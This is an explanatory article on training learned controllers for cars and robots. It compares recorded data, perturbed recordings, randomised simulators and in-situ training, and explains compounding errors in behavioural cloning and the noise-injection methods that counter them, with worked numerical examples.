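# Training learned controllers in the conditions they will be deployed in, compared with training on simulated disturbances

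## What is a learned controller, and under what conditions can it be trained?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature and switches a heater on or off. Engineers have traditionally written the rule that links measurements to commands by hand, and for many machines they still do. A learned controller instead gets its rule from training on data, and the rule is usually a neural network. Researchers have built learned controllers for cars, walking robots, video streaming and medical devices.

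A controller's outputs change its later inputs. If it steers a car wrongly, the car ends up somewhere else on the road, and the next camera image comes from there. In a program that labels photographs, by contrast, a wrong label has no effect on the next photograph. Good training data for a controller are hard to collect because they should cover the situations it will bring about, and those depend on a controller that does not exist yet. Engineers can add artificial disturbances to recordings, build a simulator, or train the controller where it will work. These methods differ a good deal in cost and danger, and how much safety the more expensive ones add is an open question.

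### One turn of the loop

Lane keeping is a simple case. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that the company comma.ai trained for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The controller takes the last two seconds of camera images as input and outputs an action, which consists of a desired turning curvature and a desired acceleration.

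Suppose the car is 20 centimetres too far to the left. The image shows the left lane line slightly closer than usual, and the network outputs a gentle curve to the right. The steering responds after a short delay, and a crosswind pushes the car a little. The camera takes its next picture from the car's new position, and the cycle repeats many times a minute. If the correction was too weak, the next image still shows the left line too close, and small deviations like this can add up until the car leaves its lane.

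In symbols, with t counting the time steps:

oₜ = h(sₜ, wₜ),  aₜ = π(oₜ),  sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ)

Here s is the state, which is everything about the car and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including its position, heading and speed and the other vehicles. The observation o is the part of the state that the sensors deliver, often incomplete and noisy. The policy π is the learned controller, which maps observations to actions. Many policies give a probability for each possible action and then draw one. The disturbance w is any influence on the system, its sensors or its actuators that the controller did not choose, such as a gust, glare on the lens or a worn steering motor. A rollout is one run of the policy in this loop. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) writes it as the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on to the end of the run.

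Over many rollouts, a controller reaches some states often and others rarely. The frequencies of these states are the controller's state distribution. A different controller on the same roads, in the same weather, has a different state distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in training and those in operation.

A policy can be trained open-loop or closed-loop. In open-loop training, it learns from recorded inputs, which its outputs do not affect. In closed-loop training, it acts in a simulator or on the real machine and learns from the situations its actions produce. Goff and colleagues use the terms off-policy and on-policy for much the same distinction.

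Learned controllers are commonly trained by behavioural cloning or reinforcement learning. Behavioural cloning is supervised learning of an expert's actions. It adjusts a policy network π to minimise the average of ‖a − π(s)‖² over recorded pairs of state s and expert action a. Reinforcement learning needs no expert. It gives the policy a numerical reward at each step and adjusts it to increase the expected sum of rewards over a rollout, usually with later rewards discounted. Cloning is open-loop and reinforcement learning is mostly closed-loop, but imitation can also be closed-loop. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) let a policy drive in a simulator and reward it for staying close to a human driver's recorded position and speed at each moment.

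### From recordings to the running system

*Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* (Karkus, Igl and colleagues, 2025), a survey by NVIDIA researchers, sorts closed-loop training techniques partly by where the actions come from (the policy's own rollouts or perturbed demonstrations) and partly by what generates the environment's response (the real world, a simulator or a generative model). These choices, with plain recordings added at one end, give a range of training conditions that runs roughly from least to most like deployment.

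Training on recorded data alone is the cheapest option. People drive, the car logs images and steering, and a network learns to reproduce the steering. The data are real, and collecting them adds no risk. But they contain only situations that human drivers got into. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a mismatch between training, which minimises error on the states the expert visited, and deployment, where the learner drives.

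Engineers noticed early that such recordings contain almost no examples of recovery, and a common fix is to perturb them. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) describes a car with three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras show the road as it would look from an off-centre car, and software warps the images to imitate further shifts and rotations. Each altered image is labelled with the steering command that would return the car to its proper position and heading within two seconds. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still included samples of this kind, with the viewpoint up to a metre to the side or a few degrees off in heading. Perturbing recordings in this way is a form of noise injection, which means adding random errors to actions, states or observations during data collection or training. These errors come from the designer rather than the policy,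 which may make quite different ones.

A policy trained in a simulator with randomised disturbances acts on the simulated system, so the loop is closed. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, reviews the main technique, domain randomisation, which trains a policy in many versions of a simulated system at once. Training maximises the average of J(π, ξ) over random draws of ξ, where ξ stands for the simulator's parameters and J(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π under them. The draws may vary masses, friction, motor delays, sensor noise, lighting or the position of a camera. Most methods draw the parameters once per episode and hold them fixed, because a simulated object that changed size at every step would produce movement with no physical cause. Some methods also apply random forces at every time step, such as to imitate gusts on a drone. The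 policy encounters only the variation that the simulator's designer thought to include.

A simulator can also start from deployment recordings. One of the two simulators that Goff and colleagues built takes a recorded road image, estimates the distance to each point in it, and redraws the scene from wherever the policy has steered the car. The redrawn image gets worse the further the car strays from the recorded path, so they usually keep the difference below four metres. Their other simulator is a world model, a network that generates the next image from earlier images and the car's motion. Both simulators use a separate vehicle model to turn commands into motion. This model varies effects such as steering delay and wind, so training here also uses domain randomisation.

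Canevaro and colleagues use the positions of objects instead of images. The policy drives one car, and all the others follow their recorded paths. The simulation stops, with a penalty, when the car leaves the drivable area, overlaps another object or departs too far from what the human driver did, because after that point the recording no longer shows how the rest of the traffic would have moved.

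Data that the deployed system itself has logged are closer still to deployment conditions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, single out human takeovers, disengagements, near-misses and rule violations as moments that reveal a model's weaknesses. They note that developers mostly use such signals offline, as a fixed dataset for one further stage of training. The logs also come from the version of the controller in service at the time, and once training has changed the policy, the new version will visit somewhat different states.

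Learning on the running system removes that lag, since the policy's updates come from what it is doing now. It is also the condition that worries engineers most. In *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) grant that closed-loop training on a real road is the most realistic option, but they raise three objections. Changing the software while it is running, without verification, is dangerous. Learning to handle a critical situation requires exposure to one, and they consider deliberate exposure unethical. Rare situations may also take extremely long to come up. These objections weigh less where a mistake does little harm, as when a video pauses to load. Training in place, or in situ, means training on data that the deployed system produces in its actual environment, whether the learning happens during operation or later from logs.

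### Three things to match

Training can be close to deployment in three separate respects: the states the policy visits, the disturbances that act on it, and what surrounds it, such as delays, sensors, other controllers and people. Deployment-matched training resembles the deployed system in all three. The training conditions differ in how closely they match deployment in each respect.

| Training condition | States | Disturbances | Surrounding components |
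|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data alone | The human driver's | Real | Real, but with a human in the controller's place |
| Recorded data with perturbations | The human driver's, plus nearby ones of the designer's choice | Real, plus artificial offsets | Real, with altered sensor images |
| Simulator with randomised disturbances | The policy's own, in an invented world | Random draws from the designer's ranges | Only what the designer modelled |
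| Simulator rebuilt from recordings | The policy's own, near the recorded path | Partly from the recording, partly modelled | Realistic scenes; other road users often on replay |
| Logs of the deployed system | Those of the version then in service | Real | Real |
| Learning on the running system | The policy's own | Real | Real |

Training conditions therefore can't be ranked on a single scale of how closely they match deployment. A plain recording contains real wind, glare and traffic, which a randomised simulator can only imitate, but not the policy's own mistakes. Moving from the recording to the simulator lets the policy train on the results of its mistakes, but loses some of the match to real conditions.

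Simulators often reproduce disturbances poorly because they generate them with crude rules. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, point out that real sensor noise depends on the state, is correlated over time and varies with temperature, light and surface, while many simulators add Gaussian noise of fixed variance. Such a disturbance is summarised, meaning that a few statistics or a single fixed recording replace the real disturbance. Control theorists have a formal reason to treat disturbances separately from the model of the machine. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis* (2024) bounds the distance between predicted and actual closed-loop behaviour, with separate terms for errors in the model and uncertainty about the disturbances.

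The components around a learned controller are easy to overlook. Aljalbout and colleagues list many of them for robots. Commands usually pass through the manufacturer's own low-level controllers, whose filters and rate limits the user often cannot inspect. Messages arrive late or go missing, and some robots then slow themselves to a safe stop. Laboratories set up "virtual walls" that override the policy near obstacles. Simulators rarely include any of this. Gao and colleagues give an example from driving, where a layer of ordinary software sits between the network's plan and the controller that moves the simulated car. Without that layer, a plan may demand harder braking than the brakes can deliver. The tracking controller, which follows positions and has no penalty on steering, then turns the wheel and spins the car, so the plan is only part of the cause. Gao and colleagues kept the layer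 in evaluation and in four of their five rounds of data collection so that the states in training would match those of the complete system.

People are the hardest part of a training environment to supply. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) notes that replaying recorded traffic is exactly right as long as the car repeats the recorded drive, but once the car deviates, other drivers should respond. A replayed driver cannot react, even to a car swerving towards them. Rule-based traffic does react, but not in the way real drivers do, according to *DriveZero* (2026). Other agents may also adapt to the controller. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) uses the term endogenous distribution shift for the case where a designer makes a controller more cautious based on observed behaviour, and the others then change their behaviour in response.

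A closed-loop simulator may therefore match the states the policy visits in deployment but not the other conditions there. The simulator in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lets the learned policy drive among other vehicles, but it represents objects on a flat map and has no sensor noise, blocked views or errors in the car's estimate of its own position. These omissions can make even the match in states partial. The states result from the policy's own actions, which a recording of a human cannot provide, but they also depend on the disturbances and everything else in the loop. If the simulator gets those wrong, the policy will visit the wrong states, or visit the right ones too rarely. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a closed loop amplifies any gap between simulation and deployment.

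This doesn't prove that a full match is necessary. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference in how well a given policy does in each. A policy that tolerates the differences between environments can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap. The case for training on simulated disturbances depends on this possibility, and experiments are needed to test whether it holds for a particular machine.

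### Scores and failures

The experiments usually measure performance by an average score. A safety-relevant failure is a collision, a loss of stability, or a breach of a physical limit. A car that leaves the road or a robot that falls over has failed in this sense, whereas a car that reaches its destination late has just performed badly.

A controller can have a higher average score than another and still crash more often. In the driving benchmark that Gao and colleagues use, a drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays four metres or more from its route. Otherwise the score depends on progress and reaches its maximum of 1 when the car covers 80% of the distance that the human driver covered. If one controller crashes on 4 of 100 drives and gets full marks on the other 96, its mean score is 0.96. If another crashes on only 2 of 100 but drives slowly, covering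 72% of the human's distance on each of the other 98, it scores 0.9 on each of those and its mean is about 0.88.

The more components a score combines, the more ways a policy may have to raise it without driving better. Yang and colleagues warn that a composite score can rise because the policy exploits an easy component, and that it can hide trade-offs between safety, progress, comfort and rule compliance. Any reasonably good controller also rarely fails seriously, so uneventful drives dominate its mean score.

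Counting failures directly is better, but a failure rate means little without the distance driven, because a car that never moves hits nothing. It also matters who caused a collision, at least in simulation, where a replayed car cannot brake and may run into the back of a slower car driven by the policy. A score of zero in the benchmark above does not always mean the car drove dangerously. A car that misses its turn and continues safely down the wrong road also scores zero, which is why Gao and colleagues report at-fault collisions and road departures separately.

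The simulator's test of success can also be wrong. *Physical AI* describes a robot that pushes a part into a hole, which the simulator records as a success because the part reached the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture. Similarly, a simulator that doesn't model tyre slip will never record a skid, however often the same policy would skid on a wet road.

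## Why does a controller that fits its training data fail once it is in charge?

A neural network can match a human driver's steering almost perfectly on recordings it has never seen and still run off the road when it drives. Engineers encountered this problem in one of the first cars steered by a neural network.

### What ALVINN's driver never did

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, at Carnegie Mellon University, built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van from camera images. He trained the first version, described in *ALVINN*, on simulated pictures of roads. It could follow a 400-metre path through a wood at 3.5 miles per hour, but it handled sharp bends badly when the simulated roads had been straighter than the real one.

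In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau then trained the network on real driving. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour while the network trained on the current image and steering direction. After five minutes, the network could drive alone at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

Pomerleau saw that this scheme alone would give the network no examples of recovery, since a person steers down the middle of the road. He therefore used an early form of perturbed recordings, in which software shifted each image sideways to create 14 extra views with corrected steering directions. He also kept a store of 200 varied scenes, because the network would otherwise have learned from a long straight stretch to go straight everywhere.

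The recordings had other gaps. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes a network trained on a dirt road with a ditch on its right side. The road was hard to make out, so the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. On the way back, with the ditch on the left, the van swerved from one side of the road to the other. According to *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, a typical four-minute training run included few or no passing cars, and the network could drive erratically when one appeared.

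Longer recordings would help the network handle the ditch and the passing cars, since a human driver encounters both. But they would add few examples of recovery, because a driver who stays in the middle of the road doesn't show the network how to return to it, however long the recording.

### How far small errors can add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can harm performance in the worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result for behavioural cloning. A run lasts T steps, and each step incurs a penalty between 0 and 1, such as 1 for every step a car spends off the road. The error ε is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. Developers can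 estimate it from held-out recordings. The learner's expected total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

To see why, let εₜ be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at step t, in the states the expert reaches at that step. The average of these T probabilities is ε, so their sum is Tε. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, it has taken the same actions as the expert would have, so it is in a state the expert would have reached. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ.

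After that, the learner may be somewhere the expert never went, and a low ε guarantees nothing there. In the worst case, each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps (counting the current one) costs 1 where the expert would have paid nothing. Adding up over all the steps at which the first disagreement could come gives

extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = T × Tε = T²ε

For a task of 100 steps and an error of 0.001, the bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10. If each mistake added cost only on the step where it happened, the extra cost would be Tε, or 0.1. The difference comes from a few very bad runs. At most one run in ten contains a disagreement, but the extra cost of such a run can be up to 100. A policy that errs on the first step of one run in ten and never recovers reaches the bound exactly, with an average error of 0.001 and an extra cost of 10. If the errors are spread evenly over the 100 steps,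 later mistakes affect fewer steps, and the extra cost is about 5.

Ross and colleagues also cite Kääriäinen's example of a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. Suppose it writes a row of identical binary digits by copying the previous digit, and miscopies one time in a thousand. If it is always given the correct previous digit, it averages 0.1 mistakes per 100 digits. If it reads its own output instead, it keeps copying a wrong digit until another miscopy corrects it, and Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 wrong digits per 100.

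T²ε is an upper bound, and many policies stay far below it. The bound allows for a policy that never recovers from a mistake, but in many tasks recovery takes only a few steps. The DAgger algorithm takes advantage of this by training the policy on states that the policy itself visits. The bound then grows only in proportion to T if the expert could recover from the policy's mistakes with little additional loss.

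### A policy with no training error

In this derivation, trouble starts when the learner makes a mistake in a familiar state. A disturbance can start it without any such mistake. Take an invented plant (the control engineer's word for the system under control) whose state is a single number x, say a vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k)

Without control, x grows by 20% per step. The expert applies u = −0.7x, which halves x at every step. The recordings cover x between −0.1 and 0.1. The learner matches the expert exactly in that range, but the recordings don't determine its output outside it. Suppose the output stays constant beyond the range, at −0.07 for x above 0.1 and at +0.07 for x below −0.1.

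| Step | Expert, from 0.4 | Learner, from 0.3 | Learner, from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.290 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.278 | 0.422 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.264 | 0.436 |
| 9 | 0.001 | 0.092 | 0.608 |
| 15 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 1.120 |

Starting from x = 0.3, the learner takes nine steps to return to states in its training data, and after that it performs as well as the expert. Starting from x = 0.4, it corrects in the right direction but too weakly, and x keeps growing. The threshold is x = 0.35, where the correction exactly offsets the growth (1.2x − 0.07 = x). Outside the range of the training data, the distance from 0.35 grows by 20% per step on either side.

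More recordings of the expert under the same conditions would not reveal this, because the learner's error on them would be zero, and so would T²ε. The bound still holds, but it compares the learner with the expert under those conditions, and the recordings contain no gust that pushes x to 0.4.

A weak but steady wind does as much harm. If it adds 0.06 to x at every step, the expert settles at x = 0.12. Under the learner, x starts at zero and leaves the range of the training data on the third step, at 0.105. It then grows without limit, because the wind and the plant's own growth add more to x at each step than the learner's correction of 0.07 removes.

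### Errors that grow exponentially

The T²ε bound counts how often the network's action differs from the expert's, which suits discrete choices such as chess moves. A steering angle is a real number, so a network will almost never match it exactly. Its error rate is then close to 1 however well it steers, which makes the bound useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a simple estimation problem, in which a learner given n exact samples of a function can reduce its average error to about 1/n and still be slightly wrong at almost every point.

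Developers measure the average size of the controller's error. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that even when this average is tiny on the states the expert visited, the controller's error once it is in charge can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

Their main theorem concerns plants that seem easy to control. The plant is exponentially stable both with the expert in control and with no control at all, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away at a fixed rate. The expert and the plant are smooth and deterministic, and the demonstrations contain no noise. The learner does not know the plant's dynamics and gets no data beyond the demonstrations. Its policy is "simple", meaning that it is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with added noise that has the same distribution in every state.

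Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of such tasks in which enough demonstrations can make the error on the expert's states arbitrarily small. But for any method that produces simple policies, the family contains a task on which the error in operation is larger by a factor that grows like 1.05ᵀ, where T is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 130. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. Replacing cloning with reinforcement learning on the same recordings does not help.

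The proof uses two plants that look the same in the demonstrations. Each has two coordinates. In the demonstrations of this part of the task, the first coordinate stays at zero, so the learner has no data on how to respond when it drifts. Suppose the learner responds to a drift of size d with an action of a × d. In one setting of the construction, each step multiplies the drift by 1.2 + a in plant A and by a − 0.95 in plant B. The drift shrinks in plant A only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in plant B only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95. These ranges don't overlap, and the learner cannot tell which plant it has, so whatever value of a it picks, small errors grow in at least one of the plants.

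Both plants would be safe with no control at all. In plant A, the interaction between the two coordinates would then make the drift die away. The expert's action cancels that interaction, and a learner that copies the expert cancels it too, without having learned the rest of what the expert would do. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a plant of this kind, random actions gave smaller errors than every learned policy. As training went on, the cloned policy's loss on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in operation rose.

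The problem is worse for plants that may be unstable without control, like the one-dimensional example. A second theorem covers every method that learns from demonstrations alone, including methods whose policies are random, non-smooth or based on the whole history of the run. For each method, there is some task on which the error grows like 2ᵀ over T steps, up to a fixed limit. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.000001 would reach 1 after 20 steps.

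This theorem requires a plant with at least 43 state variables for a run of 100 steps. In one dimension, a learner can sometimes avoid the failure the theorem describes. For example, if the plant multiplies x by either 2 or −2, the learner can infer which from two successive states and its last action, and cancel the growth from then on.

Some richer policies also fall outside the theorem about stable plants. A diffusion policy generates an action by refining random noise in several passes, so its randomness can differ from state to state. A policy with action chunking outputs several actions at once and carries them out without using new state measurements in between. On the simulated plant, the diffusion policy did better than ordinary cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions did better still.

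Chunking helps there because the policy does not react to its own errors within a chunk, and the stable plant damps them. That would not work on the example plant, where x grows by 20% at each step without feedback. Simchowitz and colleagues call their evidence on richer policies preliminary.

Knowledge of the plant or better data can also help. If the dynamics were known, the learner could be restricted to policies that stabilise the plant, and its errors would then not compound. Cloning also works if the expert's recordings spread widely enough around the usual path. Random noise during the demonstrations can provide this spread. With enough spread, a smooth policy and a small enough training error, the theorem's bound on the error in operation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run, even if the plant is unstable without control.

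### Do trained policies correct their errors?

These theorems describe the worst task in a family, and ordinary tasks may be easier. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested this on twelve simulated robot-arm tasks, including lifting an object, hanging up a tool and opening a drawer. Ten of the tasks had a trained policy that could be run in closed loop.

Goyal started each test in a state that the policy had reached by itself, then ran pairs of rollouts from that state with the same random draws. In one rollout of each pair, Goyal added a small error to the first action, about as large as the policy's typical prediction error. The policy chose a new action at every step in both rollouts. Goyal measured the distance between them over the next 24 steps to see whether the policy corrected the error. Goyal called a state stable if the distance clearly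 shrank, at a rate that would at least halve it in 24 steps, and unstable if it clearly grew, at a rate that would at least double it.

Only 3 to 88 states per task were stable, against hundreds that were not. In many of the others, errors neither clearly grew nor clearly shrank. Goyal also measured what happened when the robot carried out a planned sequence of actions without replanning. Where errors grew in that test, letting the policy replan often stopped the growth but rarely brought the robot back towards its original path, so few of those states became stable.

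The robots may still have succeeded at their tasks, since an arm that reaches for a cup along a slightly different line can still pick it up. Goyal measured distances, not task failures. Goyal also didn't measure how quickly a human operator would correct the same errors, so it's hard to say how much correction to expect.

The gap between rollouts also grew more slowly than the exponential rate the theorems allow. When recorded demonstrations of the lifting task were replayed without replanning, 70% of states counted as unstable over 8 steps but only 21% over 24. The rollouts usually separated within a few steps and then stayed about the same distance apart.

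Still, the lack of correction fits the way these policies learned. On six of the ten tasks, they had trained only on expert demonstrations, with no examples of recovery. Pomerleau had tried to supply such examples with his shifted images. The states that the policies reached also do not seem to have been unusually difficult. When Goyal replayed actions from those states without feedback, small errors grew at about the same rate as in the demonstrations.

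### When cloning is enough

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) asked in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* which tasks need more than cloning. One of their examples is a car approaching a yellow light. In recordings, a driver who is braking was nearly always braking a moment earlier, so the last action predicts the next one very well. If a driver changes between accelerator and brake on 1% of frames, a network that repeats the last action is right on the other 99%. When that network drives the car, it will keep braking after one mistaken touch of the brake.

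De Haan and colleagues had earlier attributed such failures to confusing correlation with cause. Spencer and colleagues attribute them to ordinary distribution shift, which would disappear with unlimited data covering every situation.

One analysis divides tasks into three regimes, depending on whether the policy can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and whether the expert visited the states that the learner will visit. It assumes unlimited data from the expert.

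In the easy regime, the policy can represent the expert, so with enough data both ε and T²ε go to zero. The shift is then harmless, and plain cloning works. Spencer and colleagues found that the benchmarks commonly used at the time were in this regime and that cloning did very well on them. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a method will do on harder tasks.

In the Goldilocks regime, the policy cannot match the expert exactly, perhaps because a sensor misses something the expert could see, but the expert at least occasionally visited every state that the learner will visit. Let C be the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the learner is in a state to how often the expert is. If the learner spends 3% of its time near the edge of the lane and human drivers spend 1%, the ratio there is 3. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total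 cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The extra cost of cloning is then at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. With T = 100, ε = 0.001, C = 3 and u = 5, TCuε is 1.5 and T²ε is 10, so the extra cost is at most 1.5.

Developers can improve on this without new input from the expert. They run the learner in a simulator to find out which states it visits, then give recorded examples of those states more weight in training. This removes the factor C from the bound, which falls to 0.5 if the reweighted error is still 0.001. The method works only if the simulator is accurate enough to show which states the learner will visit.

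In the hard regime, the policy cannot match the expert and reaches some states the expert never visited. C is then infinite, and reweighting cannot help because there are no examples from those states to reweight. Training therefore needs interaction with the expert, who has to supply the right actions for them.

Spencer and colleagues speculate that many real tasks fall in the Goldilocks regime. But a finite C can still be too large for the TCuε guarantee to be useful. If human drivers spend one frame in a million near the edge of the road and the learner spends one in a hundred there, C is at least 10,000. With the other numbers unchanged, TCuε is then at least 5,000, so T²ε is again the better guarantee.

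The three regimes also assume that the recordings come from the same system, with the same disturbances, that the policy will face in operation. In the one-dimensional plant, the learner that holds its output at ±0.07 fits the recordings but fails when a gust the expert never encountered pushes x past 0.35. A learner limited to straight-line rules would fit them just as well, but it would recover u = −0.7x and be safe at any x.

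## How much protection do simulated disturbances give?

A small change to the training data fixes the learned controller in the one-dimensional example. If each demonstration starts with a push that puts x anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and the expert steers back with u = −0.7x as before, the learner matches the expert over that whole range. Outside the range, its output stays constant at ±0.35. From x = 0.4, where the old learner lost control, x now falls to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The point of no return moves from 0.35 to 1.75, where 1.2x − 0.35 = x. The learner can also withstand a steady wind of up to 0.25 per step, so the earlier wind of 0.06 becomes harmless.

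The demonstrations included pushes but no wind. The pushes were enough because they took the plant to states where it would later need correcting, and the expert supplied the correction. Designers can get this effect by adding noise to an expert's actions, shifting recorded states, varying the simulator, or letting an adversary choose the disturbance.

### Noise in the expert's actions

In *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), people operated a robot while software added a random error to each command. When the robot drifted off course, the person steered it back, so the recording included a recovery.

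DART sets the noise from the learner's own mistakes. After a first batch of demonstrations it trains a policy π̂ and compares its actions with the expert's, π*, in the recorded states. Averaging over demonstrations of T steps gives a covariance matrix:

Σ̂ = average of (1/T) Σₜ (π̂(sₜ) − π*(sₜ))(π̂(sₜ) − π*(sₜ))ᵀ

The covariance matrix records how large the errors are in each direction and which ones occur together. The next batch of demonstrations uses Gaussian noise with this covariance, scaled to the total error the designer expects from the final policy. The policy then trains on all the batches, and the cycle can repeat.

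In the main physical test, a Toyota robot had to push groceries aside in a cupboard to reach a mustard bottle. Four people each gave 10 demonstrations without noise and then 30 more under each condition. Plain cloning succeeded in 49% of trials, and DART succeeded in 79% when the noise was scaled to three times the measured error. When the noise was six times the error, DART's success rate fell to 72%, perhaps because the people found that much noise hard to handle.

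Collecting data this way is also fairly safe, because the expert stays in control. On a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward by 5%. DAgger, which lets the learner act during data collection, ran policies that earned over 80% less than the expert.

*How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* (Smith, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The network had to balance a pole on a cart in simulation without being given the masses or the pole's length. It stabilised 86% of 100 test systems when the expert's demonstrations included random disturbances of the state near the balance point, and 5% when they did not. The network clearly needed the disturbances, though the task was not especially hard, since a conventional controller designed for the average masses and length stabilised 78%.

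### When noise is provably enough

Simchowitz and colleagues had shown that no learning method can rule out exponentially growing errors if it sees only clean demonstrations of a possibly unstable plant. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that noise removes this obstacle, with a single round of data collection and no further feedback from the expert. Their bound is

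trajectory error ≤ C × (T/σ²) × demonstration error

Trajectory error is the sum, over T steps, of the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's states and actions, with each step's contribution capped at 1. Demonstration error is the learner's squared error on the training data, and σ is the size of the noise. C does not depend on T, so the bound is proportional to T, like the bound for widely spread recordings.

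The theorem requires the plant and the expert to be smooth and deterministic, and the expert to act on the current state alone. The effect of any disturbance must die away exponentially when the expert is in control, although the plant may be unstable by itself. The learned policy must also be smooth, and the noise must stay below a limit that depends on how smooth the plant, expert and policy are.

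Each label must also be the action the expert intended, without the added noise. When Zhang and colleagues used the noisy actions as labels in a simulated running task, the learned controller failed badly. Some demonstrations must also be free of noise (half of them, in the theorem). In a nonlinear system, noise shifts the average path slightly, so a learner trained only on noisy runs would lack data on the path it is supposed to follow.

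Plain random noise is sufficient because it enters the plant through the actions, just as a policy's errors do. The noise pushes the state furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the learner gets the most examples there. For example, in the two plants that look identical in clean demonstrations, noise would make the first coordinate drift, and the expert's response would show the learner how to correct it.

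This seems to contradict Laskey and colleagues, who found that untuned noise, equally strong in every direction, led to unsafe policies, but the two groups used different amounts of noise. Laskey and colleagues' untuned noise had a standard deviation of 1 in every action coordinate. The largest noise that Zhang and colleagues describe changed each coordinate by about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1, and they also mixed in runs without noise. In that setup, plain noise did about as well as DART and DAgger on the running task. They leave open how much repeated feedback from the expert would add.

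Their other theorem concerns action chunking, which requires no change to the data. The bound on trajectory error does not grow with T if the plant is stable without feedback, the chunks are long enough, and the policy's planned actions would stabilise the plant as the policy implicitly models it. The minimum chunk length is modest because it grows only with the logarithm of the plant's constants. The guarantee requires the robot to carry out each chunk, so it does not cover predicting several actions and using only the first. Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a low-level controller tracks the commanded positions. The running task does not meet it, and chunking performed very badly there.

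Real demonstrations often violate the condition that the expert acts on the current state alone. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested noise injection with a scripted expert whose actions depended on earlier events. Some noise settings raised the success rate, but there was no clear evidence that the robot could work with shorter chunks. The noise also obscured what the expert was trying to do, so the experiment was not a clean test of the theory.

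### Shifted states need new labels

Designers can also shift states after recording, as Pomerleau did with camera images. This requires no extra work from the expert, but somebody has to work out the right action for each shifted state. In the example plant, the expert's action at x = 0.1 was −0.07. If designers shift that recording to x = 0.4 but keep the old label, the learner is trained to output −0.07 at 0.4, which is the same fault that made it lose control. The correct label is −0.28.

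Some methods add noise to recorded states but keep the original actions as labels. *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026) does this only to initialise the policy. The noisy copies broaden the range of inputs but contain no examples of recovery.

For shifted images of a road, simple geometry is enough to calculate the corrective steering. For other machines, a simulator or a local model of the dynamics can supply the action that leads back to the recorded path. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) combines this with DART's idea. It estimates in simulation how far a robot arm's policy strays from recorded demonstrations, shifts the recorded states by similar amounts, and relabels the actions so that they lead back to the expert's path. The expert never has to operate a robot with noise added to its controls, a task people find unintuitive.

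### Randomised simulators

Domain randomisation needs no expert, because the policy learns from rewards in the simulator. Its users hope that a policy that works across the whole range of simulated conditions will also work on the real machine.

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that helps to explain why training on simulated disturbances can work. A system multiplies its state x by 1.05 at each step and then adds the control action u, and large actions are penalized. An engineer who estimates the factor as 1.01 and treats that estimate as exact gets the rule u = −0.0424x. On the real system, each step then multiplies x by 1.05 − 0.0424 = 1.0076, so x slowly grows without limit.

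If the engineer minimises the average cost over a range of factors that extends to 1.06, any rule that leaves part of this range unstable has infinite cost there, and so an infinite average. The best rule must therefore stabilise practically the whole range, which includes the real system.

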